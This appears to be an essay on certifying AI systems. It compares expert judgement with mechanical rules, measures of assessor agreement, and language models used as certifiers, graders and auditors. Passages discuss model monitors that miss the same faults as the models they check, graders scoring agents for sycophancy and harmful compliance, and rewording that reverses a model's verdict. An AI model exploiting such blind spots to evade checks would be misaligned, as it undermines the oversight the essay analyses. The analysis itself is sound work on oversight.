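In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and those of a statistical rule. He counted one in the experts' favour, but its statistics later turned out to be faulty. In the others, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

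*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on topics from medical diagnosis to job success. In each study, experts and a mechanical procedure made predictions about the same cases. The procedure could be anything that always gives the same output for the same input, from a cut-off on one measurement to a computer program. The researchers excluded studies in which the procedure had information that the experts lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the experts had all the procedure's information and more.

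On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The mechanical predictions were clearly better in 64 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 64. If neither method had an advantage, the 72 clear differences should have split about evenly. The 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a field in which experts excel. The experts' training and experience made little difference.

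A likely reason is that people are inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, and used those weights in a formula to judge new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, although it contained nothing that the clinician didn't know.

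A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 64% of the variation in an assessor's scores comes from weighing the evidence in a consistent way, and the rest is random. If the consistent part has a correlation of 0.6 with how the systems later perform, the scores themselves have a correlation of only

0.6 × √0.64 = 0.48

A formula that reproduces only the consistent part of an assessor's judgement brings the figure back to 0.6. An authority could therefore improve on its best assessor by turning what that assessor usually does into a formula.

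This is the strongest argument against leaving verdicts to judgement, but it concerns how to combine information, and people often supplied that information. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a formula combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them highly interpretive. It predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. A certifier could similarly have experts rate how thorough the hazard workshop was and how closely the test data resemble actual use. A fixed formula would then turn their ratings into a verdict, which would remove judgement from the last step only.

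### Rare failures and new cases

The researchers in these studies could see how the patients or prisoners fared. Certifiers get much less feedback. Suppose a certifier approves ten systems a year for 20 years, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The certifier has about an 82% chance of never seeing one. A hundred such certifiers would see about 20 between them, so they could learn things from a shared record that they could not learn individually. After 20 years, however, the oldest systems in the record might have little in common with the newest.

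The shortage of outcomes that makes it hard to fit a formula also makes it hard for assessors to become skilled. Kahneman and Klein had spent much of their careers showing the failures and successes of expert intuition, respectively, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires a predictable environment and enough opportunity to learn its cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests detected them. Interviewers later identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. In contrast, the political experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years made long-term forecasts no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

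Skill in one task doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. Financial auditors seem to be good at checking accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud, although Kahneman and Klein's only source for this is a colleague's personal communication. People also can't tell from their confidence which of their intuitions are skilled. An assessor who has approved dozens of similar brake controllers, and heard about their faults, may be very good at judging them but may feel just as sure about new AI agents, having had no chance to learn how they fail.

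According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, mechanical rules outperform people both when the available cues are weak and when the environment is highly predictable. People struggle to use weak cues consistently, and in a highly predictable task even a brief lapse of attention makes them less accurate than the rule. If so, experts have their best chance of matching mechanical rules when the environment is moderately predictable.

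Experts also have an advantage when a rule omits something relevant. In Meehl's own example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this week, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg. Similarly, an assessor might learn that the manufacturer of a landing aid has changed the camera's lens, while the rulebook covers only changes to the software.

A case can seem special when it isn't. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had extra information, but it rarely helped them do better than the rule. An authority could therefore let assessors refuse a system that passes the rule, if they record the reason, but not certify one that fails it. Assessors would turn away some good systems, but they could not certify a bad one out of optimism.

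### When assessors see the same evidence

An authority can check whether assessors agree even when disasters are too rare to show which assessors are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines inter-rater reliability as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. If two assessors reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, the verdict depends partly on who assessed it.

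The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. If two assessors each approve 90% of applications at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If these assessors agreed on 85% of applications, kappa would be 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

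*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small test similar to certification. Two assessors used the same criteria and the same frozen files to score 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched on 60% of the controls and were within one point of each other on 96.7%. With only 30 controls, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%.

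The assessors mostly disagreed where a document described a safeguard, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but nothing in the files showed that the software enforced it. A rule could remove this cause of disagreement, and the framework's rule is not to count weak evidence as proof that a safeguard exists. This makes the scores more consistent, but a firm that runs the scan and keeps no record gets no credit for it.

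Agreement can be higher on narrower questions. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided how a safety system should respond to requests and draft answers, such as by warning the user or asking for a review. They chose the same action in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Questions about overall quality seem harder. The maintainers who reviewed software patches for METR accepted only 68% of the human-written patches their projects had already merged.

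### Getting better answers from the same experts

In a structured elicitation, organisers control how experts form and combine their estimates. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of next year's emergency patients will have conditions missing from its test data.

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and a range that should contain the true figure with 90% probability.
2. The experts do the same for calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know, such as how many patients arrived by ambulance last March.
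3. They give their reasons, discuss them and privately revise their estimates.
4. A fixed formula combines the results, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

Private estimates prevent the most senior person from influencing everyone else's answers. Calibration questions reveal overconfidence, for example when an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time. Written reasons let a later reviewer see whether an estimate relied on something that has since changed.

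Even simple averaging can make expert ratings much more reliable. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), experts rated simulated consultations, and the reliability of a single expert's overall rating was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula implies about 0.73 for the average of two such experts and 0.84 for four, provided their errors are independent. Averaging four experts' ratings then halves the typical error, but it removes only about a fifth if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

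The benefit of weighting experts' answers is less clear. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighted with equal averages in 33 studies. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted averages scored better in 26 of them on a measure combining calibration with precision. They were much more precise but less well calibrated. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training also helps, with less than an hour of it reducing the error in political forecasts by 6% to 11%.

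None of these gains comes from certification, and calibration questions are hardest to find where certifiers most need them. An expert who is well calibrated about ambulance arrivals may be badly wrong about an unfamiliar kind of model failure. Like Goldberg's formula, structured elicitation is still attractive because people supply the estimates and a rule combines them.

### Models that assist and models that attack

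Language models could supply some of this judgement more cheaply. *An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification* (Muth and Margraf, 2025) describes a system designed for IT-Grundschutz, a German government scheme for certifying organisations' information security. New European rules have increased the number of organisations in Germany that need security plans from about 4,500 to 29,500, and there are too few qualified certifiers.

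The scheme already contains both rules and judgement. If an application needs "very high" protection, the server it runs on normally inherits that level, which a program can work out. Several applications with "normal" needs may together raise the server's level, and somebody has to decide when they do. In the proposed design, eight language-model components would share this work. Some would look up facts about the scheme or the company, while others would propose protection levels, match equipment to standard security requirements and draft a list of improvements. One would coordinate and check the rest.

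Muth and Margraf have built only parts of their system. In early tests on a fictional company, it extracted 92.2% of the scheme's requirements correctly. It also had to match 87 objects, such as computers and rooms, to the right module of the scheme. Its first suggestion was right for 65 of them, and for 12 the right module was not among its first five. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have far surpassed, so these figures are weak evidence of what is possible now. The design leaves the final decision with qualified experts, because both people and models make mistakes. Muth and Margraf also warn that people tend to trust confident output too much, which could make the experts' approval a formality.

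In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave models a more adversarial role. They wrote formal specifications for the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a panel of model auditors attacked each one. In one task, a program had to calculate the boundaries of a plot so that no part was cut off. A specification that only required every point to lie inside the boundaries would be too weak, because a program could pass by drawing an enormous box. The correct specification also requires each side of the box to touch the outermost point on that side. Auditors look for such weaknesses by trying to write a wrong program that satisfies the specification. They also look for correct programs that the specification would reject.

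The authority doesn't have to trust the auditor, because a conventional verifier checks whether the wrong program really satisfies the specification, just as it can check a proof that an AI system has found. This is probably the safest way to use a model in certification, but it doesn't cover faults that the auditors miss.

The experiment also shows why the search matters, because about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still faulty. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the tasks without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. Writing its own specifications did not improve its results, and only 56% of them passed the audit. Most of those that failed left part of the required behaviour unconstrained. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language.

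### How far model graders can be trusted

In *Guarding with Judgment*, the two people agreed on 23,787 cases, and a separate model assessment differed from their shared answer in 932 (3.9%). That is encouraging, but cases on which two people agree are likely to be the easy ones. The result also doesn't show how the model would compare with specialists in a field such as medicine or aviation.

Comparing models with one another is easier. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three models score the same test runs for bad behaviour. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.63 for harmful compliance to 0.75 for sycophancy. Two of the models ranked the runs very similarly and the third often differed. The third may have been a poor judge, or the other two may have shared a bias, in which case an authority that followed the majority would be wrong. *CUAAudit* (2026), which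 tested models as auditors of agents that operate computers, gives other possible reasons for low agreement, such as a final screen that doesn't clearly show whether the agent succeeded.

AI reviewers can disagree even when they are built on the same model. In *Arya Forge* (2026), two such reviewers examined 200 records of financial training data. One classified 151 as useful and the other 128. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 on whether a record applied to the right jurisdiction and date, but only 0.57 on whether its numbers were correct, although that question might seem the least open to opinion.

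Some differences between verdicts come from the evidence rather than the judge. *AgentStripes* (2026) used panels of automated judges to rate AI agents from dossiers of evidence. When new judges read the same dossier, the safety verdict stayed the same in all 8 repeats. When the dossier also changed, the verdict stayed the same in 17 of 22 repeats (77%). Eight repeats are too few to be sure of the difference, because a process with a 77% agreement rate would agree eight times in a row about 13% of the time. Still, rules for compiling the dossier might improve consistency as much as a better judge would.

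The more serious risk is that a model overlooks the same faults as the model whose work it is checking. Ghanem adapts a calculation from research on human programmers. Suppose 10% of situations are hard. A model that writes software makes an error in 20% of hard situations and 1% of easy ones, and the model that checks it misses 80% of errors in hard situations and 10% in easy ones. On average, the writer errs 2.9% of the time and the checker misses 17%. If these failures were unrelated, an error would get through in 0.029 × 0.17, or about 0.5% of situations. The actual figure is

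0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7%

This is about 3.4 times as high, because both models fail in the same places. Human teams have the same problem, but it may be worse for models that share much of their training. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio by testing the checker on the writer's own errors and errors from elsewhere. He also points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. Under a scheme like Muth and Margraf's, certifiers could record their own opinion of a sample of cases before seeing the model's.

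### Automation without a rule that anyone can state

Even if these problems were solved and an authority let a model decide every application, certification would be automated but not formalised. Publishing the model's instructions would not change this, because an instruction such as "certify if the hazard analysis is adequate" does not determine the verdict.

The authority could at least freeze the model and remove randomness, so that the same file always received the same verdict. This would improve on clinicians who judge the same case differently on different occasions. The frozen model would also count as a mechanical procedure under the definition Grove and colleagues used. Their meta-analysis therefore supports consistent procedures in general and gives no special support to rules that people can read.

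If a frozen model rejects a manufacturer's file, the manufacturer may have to submit many versions to find out what matters, and might discover that different wording is enough to get it accepted. In one study that Ghanem cites, trivial changes to names in a program reversed GPT-4's verdict on its security about one time in six. Newer models may be more consistent, but an authority would have to test this before relying on one.

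### Who certifies the certifier

An automated certifier is an AI system whose decisions have serious consequences, so by the authority's standards it should have a certificate too. If another model issues that certificate, the second model also needs one, and so on. One way to stop this regress would be to explain how the first model works, but nobody can yet do that well enough for a large network.

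Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) offers the best reply. According to his computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time, and nobody has to trace how the system reached it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside, and Durán divides it into the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes through which people come to see it as reliable. On this view, the chain of certifiers can end with a good record and sound methods, much as people trust doctors without knowing what happens in their brains.

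Durán's own example shows that good performance isn't enough to make a system reliable. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, which it did with about 95% accuracy. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had found a real pattern. Durán still considers it unreliable, because high predictive accuracy doesn't establish that an output is true or has scientific value. Critics also pointed out that many of the criminals' photographs came from the police, while the other people's came from the internet, so the network may have learned to recognise where a photograph came from.

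His standard of "most of the time" is also too weak for a certifier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications concern dangerous systems, and a model passes 30 of those and wrongly refuses 10 safe ones. It is right 96% of the time, yet it passes 60% of the dangerous systems. An authority can fix this by setting a separate limit for each kind of error, but to measure the errors it needs applications for which it knows the right verdict. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators of AI systems often lack such answers and use substitutes such as expert consensus. A model that scores well against a consensus reproduces the experts' verdicts, including the wrong ones.

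It is also unclear which track record counts. A model may have judged 500 landing aids correctly but never assessed an agent that moves money. Someone has to decide whether the new application is similar enough for the record to apply. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to reliabilism, because any process belongs to many classes and may be reliable in some but not in others.

Durán's account stops the regress, but people have to choose the indicators and decide how widely they apply. They could do this once for each automated certifier instead of once for each application, which would be much less work. Authorities already appoint human assessors on much the same kind of evidence, so it would be unfair to demand proof only of machines. Machines do call for more caution in one respect, because a model used by a hundred authorities will make the same mistake in every office, while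 a hundred human assessors will make somewhat different ones.

### Answering for the verdict

Accuracy doesn't determine who should be responsible. When a certified aircraft crashes, a court can order an institution to pay compensation and a minister can dismiss its head, but neither can do this to a neural network. Ghanem argues that current governance arrangements don't allow people to delegate accountability to a machine, however well it performs. Muth and Margraf, by contrast, would keep experts in charge because the system makes mistakes, a reason that would weaken if the system improved.

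But someone can be responsible for a verdict without having made it. In Holloway's thought experiment, an official approves software on the word of the oracle Quinn. The official hasn't judged the software, but can still be responsible for relying on Quinn. An authority that relied on a model could likewise be responsible for choosing it, monitoring the results and compensating people harmed by the model's errors.

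Requiring people to decide every case could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a model wrongly passes 2 of 50 dangerous systems, and officials who are free to overrule it pass 5. Requiring a human verdict would then put three more dangerous systems into use. Defenders of human verdicts might accept the extra errors for some decisions, such as whether a person goes to prison, but such errors are much harder to defend for the brakes of a car.

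The opposite danger is that officials are held responsible for verdicts they don't control. An official who must sign forty automated verdicts a day can't examine any of them properly, and may serve mainly as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish has called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Making the institution liable instead of the official would put the pressure on those who decide how many verdicts each official signs. Officials would also need the power to suspend the model when its verdicts look wrong. Ghanem thinks people should keep that power in any case.

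People affected by a verdict may also want reasons. A model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. An authority could require every refusal to name an unmet requirement that a person can check. This is fairly easy, because one fault is enough to justify a refusal, but approvals are harder to explain. If passengers ask why the authority let a faulty landing aid into service, it can show them the model's record on earlier applications, but not which considerations led the model to approve this one.
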